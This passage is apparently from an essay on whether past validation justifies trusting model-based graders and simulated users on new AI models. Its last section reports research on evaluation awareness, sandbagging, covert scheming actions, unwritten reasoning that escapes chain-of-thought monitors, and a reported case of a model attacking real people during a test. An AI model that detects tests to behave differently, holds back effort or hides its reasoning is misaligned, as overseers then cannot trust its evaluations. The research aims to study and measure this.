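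Under Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because a hidden fault anywhere can spoil a result. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, places members of two groups at random on a board and moves those with too few neighbours of their own kind. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek therefore require scientists to show that each source of reliability is itself reliable, which creates a chain of justifications. They admit they can't say where the chain ends. If it ends in something scientists accept without evidence, their theory is closer to the entitlement view than it first appears.

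In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to other algorithms, including machine learning. He groups the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, connection with established scientific knowledge and practice, and acceptance after scrutiny by the relevant communities. An algorithm is reliable if it would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so reliability, he writes, is "not merely a matter of track record". Past results are evidence of reliability, but they can be misleading if they cover the wrong cases.

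Durán's example of accuracy without justification is a 2016 face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The classifier's AUC was 0.954, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it would score the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this does not justify believing that any particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the classifier does not draw on what researchers know about these.

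A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States, although journalists found that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán suggests that the system's design reflected the practices of the place where it was developed. Its American record was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, although the local doctors were not necessarily right wherever they disagreed with it.

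### Errors that a good record can hide

John Symons and Jack Horner raised a more general difficulty in 2014. Scientists often estimate an instrument's error rate from a sample of its results. This works well for many physical instruments because their errors change gradually. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 22 °C is probably about right at 21 °C. But a program can contain an instruction that applies only at exactly 21, so it can be right at 20 and 22 and still be wrong at 21.

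Every "if" in a program can send the calculation along a different path. Thirty independent yes-or-no choices allow $2^{30}$ paths, more than a billion, which is too many for anyone to test. Symons and Horner also point out that software errors are not randomly distributed among the paths, so success on the tested paths may be weak evidence about the others. This is a serious objection to computational reliabilism if the claim that a simulation is reliable depends on the tested paths.

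Testers can still estimate some error rates despite this objection. Suppose they draw 300 cases at random from those the program will be used on, and it gets every one right. If its error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, however the errors are distributed inside the program. But they need to know the correct answers, and the estimate applies only to the same mix of cases. A new application might constantly run a part of the code that the old one almost never reached.

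The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, shows that a good record can be misleading. Durán blames the overdoses on inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of backup safety mechanisms. Some of the software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had one of the same faults but also had hardware locks that prevented an overdose when the fault occurred. The software had seemed safe partly because of these locks, which the Therac-25's designers left out.

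Alvarado also concludes that people often need to know how opaque software fails, even when its success rate shows that it usually works. Unless they know something about the source of its errors, they cannot predict which changes in its use will make the errors more common.

### Tests that a wrong simulation would fail

Parker proposed in 2008 that scientists should judge simulations by how severe their tests are, an idea she took from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A simulation passes a severe test of a hypothesis if it would probably not have given the results it did had the hypothesis been false. Parker complained that much evaluation of simulations was "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data".

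A calculation shows why severity matters, although Mayo's approach doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses in this way. Suppose a simulation is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a right one would pass a test 95% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the simulation is right from 50% to only 51% if a wrong one would pass 90% of the time, but to 90% if a wrong one would pass 10% of the time.

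Matching known data is often a weak test of a simulation, because modellers may have adjusted the simulation to fit that data. If they adjust a climate simulation until it reproduces twentieth-century temperatures, it will match those temperatures whether or not it represents clouds correctly. A match with observations not used in the adjustment is better evidence.

Parker wanted philosophers to identify the standard types of error in simulations and ways to look for each one. The table gives four examples of how this could work.

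| Possible error | A test that would probably reveal it | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the code | Run a case whose exact solution is known | Mistakes that affect only other cases |
| Cells that are too large | Shrink them and see whether the answer settles at the expected rate | Wrong equations |
| A wrong formula for one process | Compare that part of the simulation with a laboratory experiment | Errors in how the parts interact |
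| Adjusted numbers that hide another error | Compare the results with observations not used in the adjustment | Errors that appear only under new conditions |

A simulation can therefore pass severe tests for some errors even when nobody can check its final result. Passing several such tests may justify considerable trust, but only about the errors that someone has thought to look for.

The same reasoning shows what was wrong with the face classifier. Wu and Zhang retrained it after assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This was a reasonably severe test of whether the classifier had been so accurate only because it could find patterns in any set of labels. It did not test whether police and courts treat people differently because of how they look. If they do, the real labels would be related to faces, and the classifier would give the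 same results without detecting any tendency to commit crimes.

### Adequate for what?

Nearly every simulation is wrong about something, so testing whether one is entirely correct would be pointless. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker argues that scientists should instead ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. That depends on what they want to know, how accurately they need to know it, who will use the model and in what circumstances.

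A simulation with artificial viscosity may be adequate for an engineer who wants to know how hard a blast will hit a wall, but it is useless for a physicist studying the inside of a shock wave, because the technique deliberately makes the shock much thicker than a real one. Any single grade for the simulation would be wrong for at least one of these uses.

Parker likewise defines a simulation as reliable in a domain of application if most of the results it would produce there are accurate enough. A forecasting system might reliably predict the next day's high temperature at Heathrow airport over the coming year but be much less reliable for all major European airports over the next five years.

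This leaves the problem of choosing the domain. A single London forecast can belong to the set of all London forecasts, the set of winter ones, and the set of those made after a certain kind of weather. The system may have a different success rate in each set. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Parker mentions it without trying to solve it. Stating the purpose helps, because someone who issues heat warnings can ignore the winter forecasts. But the most relevant set is often very small. A system that has made thousands of accurate forecasts may have been tested on only a few extreme heatwaves.

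### When past success counts

All these philosophers can give some weight to past success, but they attach different conditions to it.

| Approach | Past success supports a new result if |
|---|---|
| Credentials (Winsberg) | skilled people use the same technique within the scope where it has worked |
| Entitlement (Barberousse and Vorms, Beisbart) | nothing gives a reason for doubt; trust does not have to wait for a record |
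| Independent warrant (Symons and Alvarado) | the record belongs to this simulation, and theory and good engineering also support it |
| Computational reliabilism (Durán and Formanek) | the record shows a lasting tendency to be right in this domain, and the methods used to judge it were themselves reliable |
| Severe testing (Parker) | the simulation would probably have failed in the earlier cases if it had the error now in question |
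| Adequacy for purpose (Parker) | the earlier uses needed similar accuracy, about similar quantities, in similar conditions |

Suppose a program has accurately simulated shock waves around supersonic aircraft for many years, and engineers want to use it for a capsule returning from space. The capsule travels so fast that the air around it becomes hot enough to break molecules apart, but the program treats air as a gas whose molecules stay whole.

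The program's record then supports some parts of the new simulation better than others. Artificial viscosity may still be within its established scope, since the capsule also creates a shock wave. But the description of the air is outside that scope, because the aircraft simulations would have been just as accurate even if the program could not handle broken molecules, so they did not severely test that ability. Even someone who trusts the simulation by default now has a specific reason to doubt it.

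The approaches differ more when nobody knows of a relevant change. If the capsule flew only slightly faster than the aircraft, a defender of entitlement could keep using the program until they saw signs of a problem. Symons and Alvarado would first want evidence from the new conditions. Under Parker's approach, the engineers would identify errors that the higher speed could plausibly cause and run experiments that would reveal them, such as measuring how air behaves at the higher temperature. They could do this in a laboratory before anyone had flown the capsule.

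## Does past success justify using these methods on a new class of models?

The engineers in the capsule example know what has changed. They can calculate how hot the air will get, and chemistry tells them what happens to its molecules at that temperature. An evaluator who applies an established grader to a new model usually has only a validation study on earlier models and an argument like this:

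1. On earlier models' answers, the grader's verdicts closely matched people's.
2. The grader's errors on the new model's answers will be like its errors on the earlier ones.
3. So its score for the new model is about as accurate as its scores for the earlier models.

The premise about errors often goes unstated, and the validation study doesn't establish it. As David Hume pointed out, every inference from past to future needs some premise of this kind, so this isn't a flaw specific to graders. But an evaluator still needs a reason to believe this one.

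Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why a record of past success alone can't give us a reason to expect success on new cases. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green", but it also fits "emeralds are green if examined before next year and blue otherwise". Nobody takes the second hypothesis seriously, but with graders the rival hypothesis can be ordinary. A grader may recognise wrong answers in general, or only when the mistake is fairly obvious. If the earlier models mostly made obvious mistakes, the validation study fits both hypotheses equally well.

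Past success with model-based graders and simulated users is projectable if it gives good reason to expect them to succeed in a new application. This is most doubtful for a new class of models, meaning models that differ from those used in validation in a way that could change the methods' errors. For example, the new models might be much more capable, reason at length or use tools.

### What a changed error rate does to a score

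The grader in the earlier correction example accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose it still accepts 90% of a new model's correct answers but now accepts 40% of the wrong ones. If the new model is right 60% of the time, the grader passes 54 of its 60 correct answers and 16 of its 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 70%. The old correction then gives

$$\frac{0.70-0.20}{0.90-0.20}\approx 0.71.$$

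The evaluator reports a corrected score of 71% for a model that is right 60% of the time, which is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected score. With 1,000 graded answers and the old calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% margin is about 8 points, so the interval excludes the true value, and the evaluator could not tell this from the calculation.

In general, if the grader's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers change from $a$ and $w$ to $a'$ and $w'$, the old correction is off by

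$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{(a'-a)\,\theta+(w'-w)\,(1-\theta)}{a-w}.$$

The size of the error depends on how good the tested model is. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same rise from 20% to 40% in the share of wrong answers accepted adds only 3 points to the corrected score, because there are few wrong answers to accept. But if the grader accepted 80% of that model's correct answers instead of 90%, the corrected score would be 13 points too low. For very capable models, a grader's failure to recognise correct answers is therefore the bigger risk.

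The error rates can change even if the grader treats each kind of answer exactly as before. Suppose it accepts 10% of answers with an obvious mistake and 60% of answers with a subtle one:

| | Share of wrong answers with an obvious mistake | Share with a subtle mistake | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| New model | 40% | 60% | 40% |

A better model plausibly makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot.

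The overall rate of agreement can hide this. When the earlier model was right 60% of the time, the grader's verdicts were correct on 86% of its answers. If the new model is right 90% of the time and the grader accepts 40% of its wrong answers, the verdicts are correct on 87%. Agreement rises even though the grader accepts twice the share of wrong answers that it did before.

### When the tested model changes

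*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, tested whether a model-based grader does as well on answers by models as on answers by people. The test used 15 exam cases with three solutions each: one by an unaided person, one by a person working with AI, and one by a model. Three legal experts graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The expert who wrote the case also graded each solution. The model-based grader, GPT-5.4-mini, received a reference solution and a rubric with ten criteria.

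They then applied a test, devised by Calderon and colleagues in 2025, of whether a model can replace a human reviewer. The relevant version uses the case author's grade as the standard. For each of the five reviewers, it compares how far the reviewer's and the grader's grades are from that standard, with some allowance in the grader's favour. The grader passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers. It passed on the human solutions, where it did well enough against three of the five, but failed on the model-written solutions, where it did well enough against none.

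This apparent failure of the premise rests on a very small sample. The grader gets credit against a reviewer only if the comparison is statistically convincing, and each reviewer had marked an average of 18 human solutions and only 9 model-written ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. A grader that was equally good on both kinds of solution would therefore have been less likely to pass on the model-written ones. Even the pass on human solutions is uncertain, since Nagl and colleagues report a winning rate of 0.60 with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95.

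Other results from the same solutions point in the same direction. The correlation between the grader's scores and the reviewers' was 0.76 on human solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones, and for the criterion "is the result correct" it fell from 0.76 to 0.62. With only 15 model-written solutions, though, the true correlation behind the 0.64 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The winning rate also fell for all six graders that Nagl and colleagues tried, but they all marked the same 15 solutions and were compared with the same reviewers, so this is much weaker evidence than six independent results. The study gives a reason to recheck a legal grader on model-written work, but it can't show how much worse the grader is there.

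A stronger model can also expose errors in the human solutions used to grade it. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. The physicists at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but after consulting other experts, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had solved 49 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 46. Four uncorrected mistakes that lowered only Astra's score would have put it behind Opus.

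If an evaluator had used the original solutions as an answer key, the grader would have rejected correct answers, as in the example where the corrected score came out 13 points too low. Earlier models might never have revealed the faulty solutions, because a model that fails a problem is correctly marked wrong even when the key is faulty. The physicists could settle the matter by redoing the calculation. For work with no such check, a disagreement between experts and a stronger model may stay unresolved.

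Changes in the tested model affect simulated users differently, because simulated users have to react to whatever the model does. Researchers have compared τ-bench's simulated customers with people only with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 as the agent. Suppose a new model asks a dozen clarifying questions before acting. A simulated customer whose instructions contain five facts would have to make up the rest, while a real customer might look up the order or get annoyed and give up. The same simulator would then make new errors, because no earlier model had put it in this situation.

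This makes users' reactions more informative for a new application than their average politeness or message length. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) starts simulated users from the same points in real conversations that real users had reached, and examines what they do after the model disagrees with them. If a simulator reacts to disagreement, delay and repeated questions as people do, there is more reason to trust it with a model that does all three more often.

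### When the grader or simulated user changes

Evaluators also replace the model that does the measuring, often with a stronger one. An old validation study then applies to a grader that is no longer in use. The effect on scores can be unpredictable. In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring results, updates raised the average mark in some cases and lowered it in others.

Replacing a grader with a better one invalidates the old grader's correction, even if the new grader makes fewer errors of every kind. Suppose the new grader accepts 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 60.2%, and applying the old correction would change this accurate score to 57.4%.

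This matters less if stronger models are reliably better graders, because evaluators could drop the old correction and expect a smaller error than before. The best evidence that they are comes from questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in JudgeBench, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the older GPT-4o. But the tested models improve too. If a laboratory uses its newest model to grade its newest model, the job gets harder as fast as the grader gets better. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers this situation, and it implies that such a grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

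There is similar evidence for simulation. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions from 20 collections, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. Their score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the human answers $P$, relative to a prediction $U$ that gives every option the same share:

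$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{d(P,Q)}{d(P,U)}\right).$$

For a question with two options, the distance $d$ is simply the difference between the percentages. If 70% of people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train, an even split is 20 points off. A model that predicts 82% is 12 points off and scores 40. A model that predicts 90% is no closer than the even split and scores 0. (To keep the scores stable, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance over a whole collection instead of the distance for one question.)

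The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better. Qwen 2.5 scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. Across models, scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. This correlation is the strongest support here for expecting more capable models to simulate better.

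Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it (39.5). In their tests, training models to follow instructions made them better at predicting answers on which people mostly agree and worse where people are divided. Current chat models may therefore suit an evaluator who needs a typical simulated customer better than one who needs a realistic spread of customers.

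SimBench also tests prediction rather than role-play. A model may know that 40% of pupils make a certain mistake in algebra and still be unable to play a pupil who makes it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* cites several studies in which simulated people knew too much. Simulated participants answered questions more accurately than real ones, and simulated searchers and pupils had a "curse of knowledge". This problem could get worse as models learn more, which is consistent with Naous and colleagues' finding that better assistants made worse simulated users. A stronger model's higher SimBench score is therefore a reason to test it as a simulated user, but does not show how well it will do.

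### When the tasks change

A grader that does well on chat answers or exam questions may be useless for judging something else. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as what research would help when defences look strong in tests but fail in deployment. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

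The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with high confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, while the models' agreement ranged from about 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about 10 points either way, so only the best model, Claude Fable 5, did better than random guessing, and only narrowly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Opus 5 is also newer than Fable 5, so evaluators could not have relied on a later model to be a better judge, at least on this task.

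Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them, which Baig and colleagues had told both researchers and models not to focus on. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove their choice in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Grading a chatbot mostly involves checking that an answer addresses the question, so the same tendency would have counted as a strength in a validation study on chat answers.

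The order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models with the largest shifts still tended to score worst.

TASTE is weaker evidence about the models' judgment than the gap between 60% and 77% suggests. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The 77% comes from people who had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models did not do. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels record which proposal researchers preferred rather than which would have led to better results, and even a perfect judge of research would disagree with some of them.

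More reasoning may also help some models. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other models in this comparison improved in both formats.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took first place on a different test, the "experimental research taste" benchmark TasteVal. Mowshowitz adds that TasteVal may mainly measure experimental design, that critics see serious problems with it, and that leaked material may have raised Astra's score. If TasteVal does mainly measure experimental design, Astra's first place is weak evidence of how well the model would judge proposals like those in TASTE.

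A study at Carnegie Mellon University, reported by Inc. Russia, shows the same unevenness within one set of verdicts. Nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems set by specialists from US national laboratories, and GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting 135 papers. Scientists always agreed with Astra on the direction of the research, but they agreed on its scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Astra found 21 papers free of scientific integrity violations, and 11 of those were its own. Astra may well have been the best system, but it could also have missed faults in its papers that come from its own weaknesses. The agreement on direction doesn't rule this out, since scientists disputed about a third of Astra's judgments of quality.

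### The extrapolator's circle

An evaluator can check whether a grader's errors have stayed the same by having people judge the new model's answers. But if people judge every answer, the evaluator no longer needs the grader. Hullman and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with simulated survey participants.

Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), his book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists test chemicals on animals because they can't test them on people. The results carry over only if the animal resembles people in the relevant respects. But if toxicologists had to know what the chemical does to people in order to establish that resemblance, the animal test would be pointless.

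Steel thought that scientists can often escape the circle by learning how an effect comes about and comparing only the steps that are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on crops such as peanuts, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Liver enzymes turn it into a form that damages DNA, and other enzymes then make that form harmless. Rats and mice are similar in the first step, but mice are much better at the second. Researchers studied the same enzymes in human liver tissue and found that the second step is more like the rat's, so they could tell that rats were the better guide without testing whether the poison causes cancer in people.

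An evaluator could reason in the same way about a grader that compares final answers with a key. The grader finds the final answer, then checks whether it matches the key. Testing a more capable model makes little difference to the matching. Finding the answer is more likely to differ, for instance if the new model writes pages of reasoning with several provisional results. Someone can check that step on a few dozen answers without solving the problems. There is no comparable account of how a grader decides that one research proposal is better than another, so an evaluator can't say which step to compare.

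Engineers can use the equations of fluid flow to predict what a change in speed or temperature will do, so they can tell in advance that broken molecules will be a problem for the capsule and artificial viscosity probably won't. Evaluators who use language-model simulators have no comparably established theory of how customers respond to a chatbot, or of which features of a model's training determine how well it imitates customers. On Winsberg's account, a technique's credentials hold within the scope where it has worked. Without a governing theory, evaluators often find out where that scope ends only after they have used the technique outside it.

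Many useful methods worked before anyone understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Aspirin's record justified giving it to more patients of the same kind, but would not have justified prescribing a new drug just because it resembled aspirin. A grader's record can likewise justify using the same grader on similar models and tasks.

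The dispute over default trust matters mostly for small changes, such as a minor update to the tested model. The two sides nearly agree about a new class of models, because default trust ends when there are specific reasons for doubt, and results like those from BenGER and TASTE are such reasons. The old record also falls short of Parker's requirement if earlier models made few subtle mistakes, because a grader that could not detect such mistakes would have passed the same validation.

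### What would make the old record count

An evaluator can test the grader's sensitivity without first judging the new model's work by planting errors in its answers. The evaluator makes changes that would spoil a correct answer, such as reversing a key conclusion, and counts how often the grader's verdict gets worse. If this happens as often as it did with earlier models' answers, the new model's style and length are not hiding mistakes of that kind. The check is incomplete because the new model's own mistakes may be subtler than the planted ones. In Hassell and colleagues' tests, the share of damaging edits that one grader caught depended heavily on which model had written the edits.

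Gradual change can also support the premise. If a grader's error rates have barely moved over several generations of tested models, the next generation is a smaller leap. But the relevant sample is then the number of models, however many answers people have labelled. Suppose that a grader accepted 15%, 20% and 25% of the wrong answers from three earlier models, and that people had labelled so many answers that these figures are exact. If error rates vary between models roughly according to a normal distribution, and the new model is one more draw from it, the 95% prediction interval for its rate is

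$$0.20 \pm 4.30\times 0.05\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac13},$$

which runs from 0 (the formula gives a slightly negative value) to about 45%. Three closely studied models therefore can't rule out the jump to 40% in the example. Ten models with the same spread would narrow the interval to between about 8% and 32%. All of this assumes that the new model resembles a random draw from the same population, and a new class of models may not.

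Evaluators can test that assumption on past models. They can estimate a grader's errors on one year's models, use them to correct the next year's scores, and compare the corrected scores with human judgments. A grader that passes this test several times has a record of successful extrapolation, which is closer to the evidence the argument requires than a record of agreement. Zerhoudi ran a similar test across countries rather than years. Subtracting the shared error found in one set of countries made the simulators' estimates for other countries more accurate, but showing this required human data from both sets.

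The most direct evidence is a spot check on the new model. Suppose people label 100 random answers from the model that is right 60% of the time, so about 40 are wrong. If the grader still accepted 20% of wrong answers, it would accept about 8 of those 40, and rarely more than 13. At the new rate of 40%, it would accept about 16, so the check would probably reveal the change.

The same check is much weaker for a model that is right 90% of the time. Only about 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, and the grader accepts about 4 of them instead of 2. An unchanged grader would accept 4 or more about 12% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the grader had changed. Finding 40 wrong answers would take about 400 labels. For such a model, the more harmful change is a grader that rejects correct answers, and the check still detects this well because the sample contains about 90 correct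 answers.

If the labelled answers are a random sample of the new model's work, the evaluator can use them for prediction-powered inference as well as for testing the old correction. This method requires no assumptions about earlier models, but the old record can still help the evaluator choose a grader that is likely to reduce the number of labels needed.

Without new human judgments, an evaluator can still calculate how much the grader's error rates would have to change to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the grader accepted 90% of an earlier model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, giving a score of 62% to a model that was right 60% of the time. The same grader gives a new model 80%. For the new model to be no better than the old one, the grader would have to accept at least 65% of its wrong answers, if it still accepts 90% of the correct ones. Few evaluators would find that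 plausible for a grader with a good answer key, so the old record may be enough to conclude that the new model is better. If the new model had scored 65%, a rise from 20% to 27.5% in the share of wrong answers accepted would explain the whole difference.

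## What happens when the tested model recognises or adapts to the evaluation?

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently than it otherwise would, much as a learner usually drives more carefully with an examiner in the car. Even if the grader scores every response correctly, the evaluation can then misjudge how the model behaves outside the test. By contrast, the grader errors described so far would occur whether or not the model knew about the test.

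Human labels can correct a grader's errors but not a change in the tested model's behaviour. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of problems but recognises the test, holds back and solves only 60%. People who check its answers will correctly mark 40% of them as wrong. Prediction-powered inference will then accurately estimate the model's score on the test at about 60%, which is 20 points below what it can do.

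A model may recognise during a test that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Earlier training may also have shaped its answers to suit graders, even if it doesn't recognise the test.

### Detecting recognition

The simplest way to test whether a model recognises evaluations is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured the AUC, which is how often a model rated an evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a real-use transcript. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

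Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. A model that called every transcript a test would get an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. The results also depend on which real transcripts are included. All six models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so including more of them would make tests seem easier to spot.

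These figures measure how well a model can recognise an evaluation when asked, not how often it would consider the question unprompted. Researchers can look for unprompted recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they will miss any that it doesn't write down. Recent models can do substantial reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, whereas earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

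Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. An investigator uses tools that read this activity to review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the choices changed.

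AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a pre-release version of the same model, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The two figures are compatible because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

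### What gives a test away

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour as signs that a setting is artificial. More capable models are better at spotting these signs, so an evaluator can't assume that a setting is realistic enough for a new model just because earlier models rarely questioned it.

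A tested model could plausibly recognise a simulated customer from its writing, though the evidence about simulated users is indirect. Simulated customers are wordier and more polite than people, and one used far more long dashes. Li and colleagues found that, for four of six models, one of the most useful questions was whether an exchange seemed spontaneous and informal.

Using people as customers would remove the clue given by the simulated customer, but the invented store might still reveal to the tested model that it is being evaluated. The τ-bench studies used the same store with human and simulated customers. If recognising the store changed the model's behaviour in both conditions, comparing them would not have shown the effect.

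Evaluators can make a test more realistic by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. The new models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

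The replays also gave useful forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools whose responses depend on outside conditions. The method needs no simulated user because it stops after one reply, but this means it can't show whether a model would complete a ten-turn task.

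### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognition alone doesn't distort a score. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share $q$ of test cases and a share $r$ of real ones. Its success rate is $p_1$ when it believes this and $p_0$ when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{test score} - \text{real success rate} = (q-r)(p_1-p_0).$$

Even if a model recognises every test, this doesn't bias its score if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. But suppose it recognises 80% of tests, never suspects real requests, and succeeds 70% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% otherwise. It would then score 68% on the test but succeed on only 60% of real requests, so its test score would be 8 points too high.

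Researchers can't reliably estimate $p_1-p_0$ by comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the most artificial tasks may also be easier or harder. They get better evidence by changing what the model believes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this by editing models' reasoning in tests of covert actions such as lying. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, removing the thought that this was a test made covert actions more common, and adding it made them rarer. The two organisations had also trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that greater awareness of tests may have affected such results.

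Anthropic suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. This increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising the tests explained only part of its improvement.

Models can also behave worse in a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real sessions.

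The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The real sessions matched the test cases only approximately, which may explain some of the gap in success rates between the test and real use. If the written reasoning revealed all recognition, then by the formula above, recognition would need to lower the success rate by at least 47 percentage points to explain the largest gap alone. Test rankings matched real use better than test success rates did, since models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

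A model's stated belief that it is being tested may not explain its behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

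### What follows for capability scores

These findings all come from tests of conduct, so they don't show that capability scores are wrong by similar amounts. A model that recognises a test can behave more honestly, but recognising the test doesn't enable it to solve a problem beyond its ability. Recognition could still lower a capability score if the model withholds effort, or raise it if the model puts in more effort than it would for a user or gets the answers without solving the problems.

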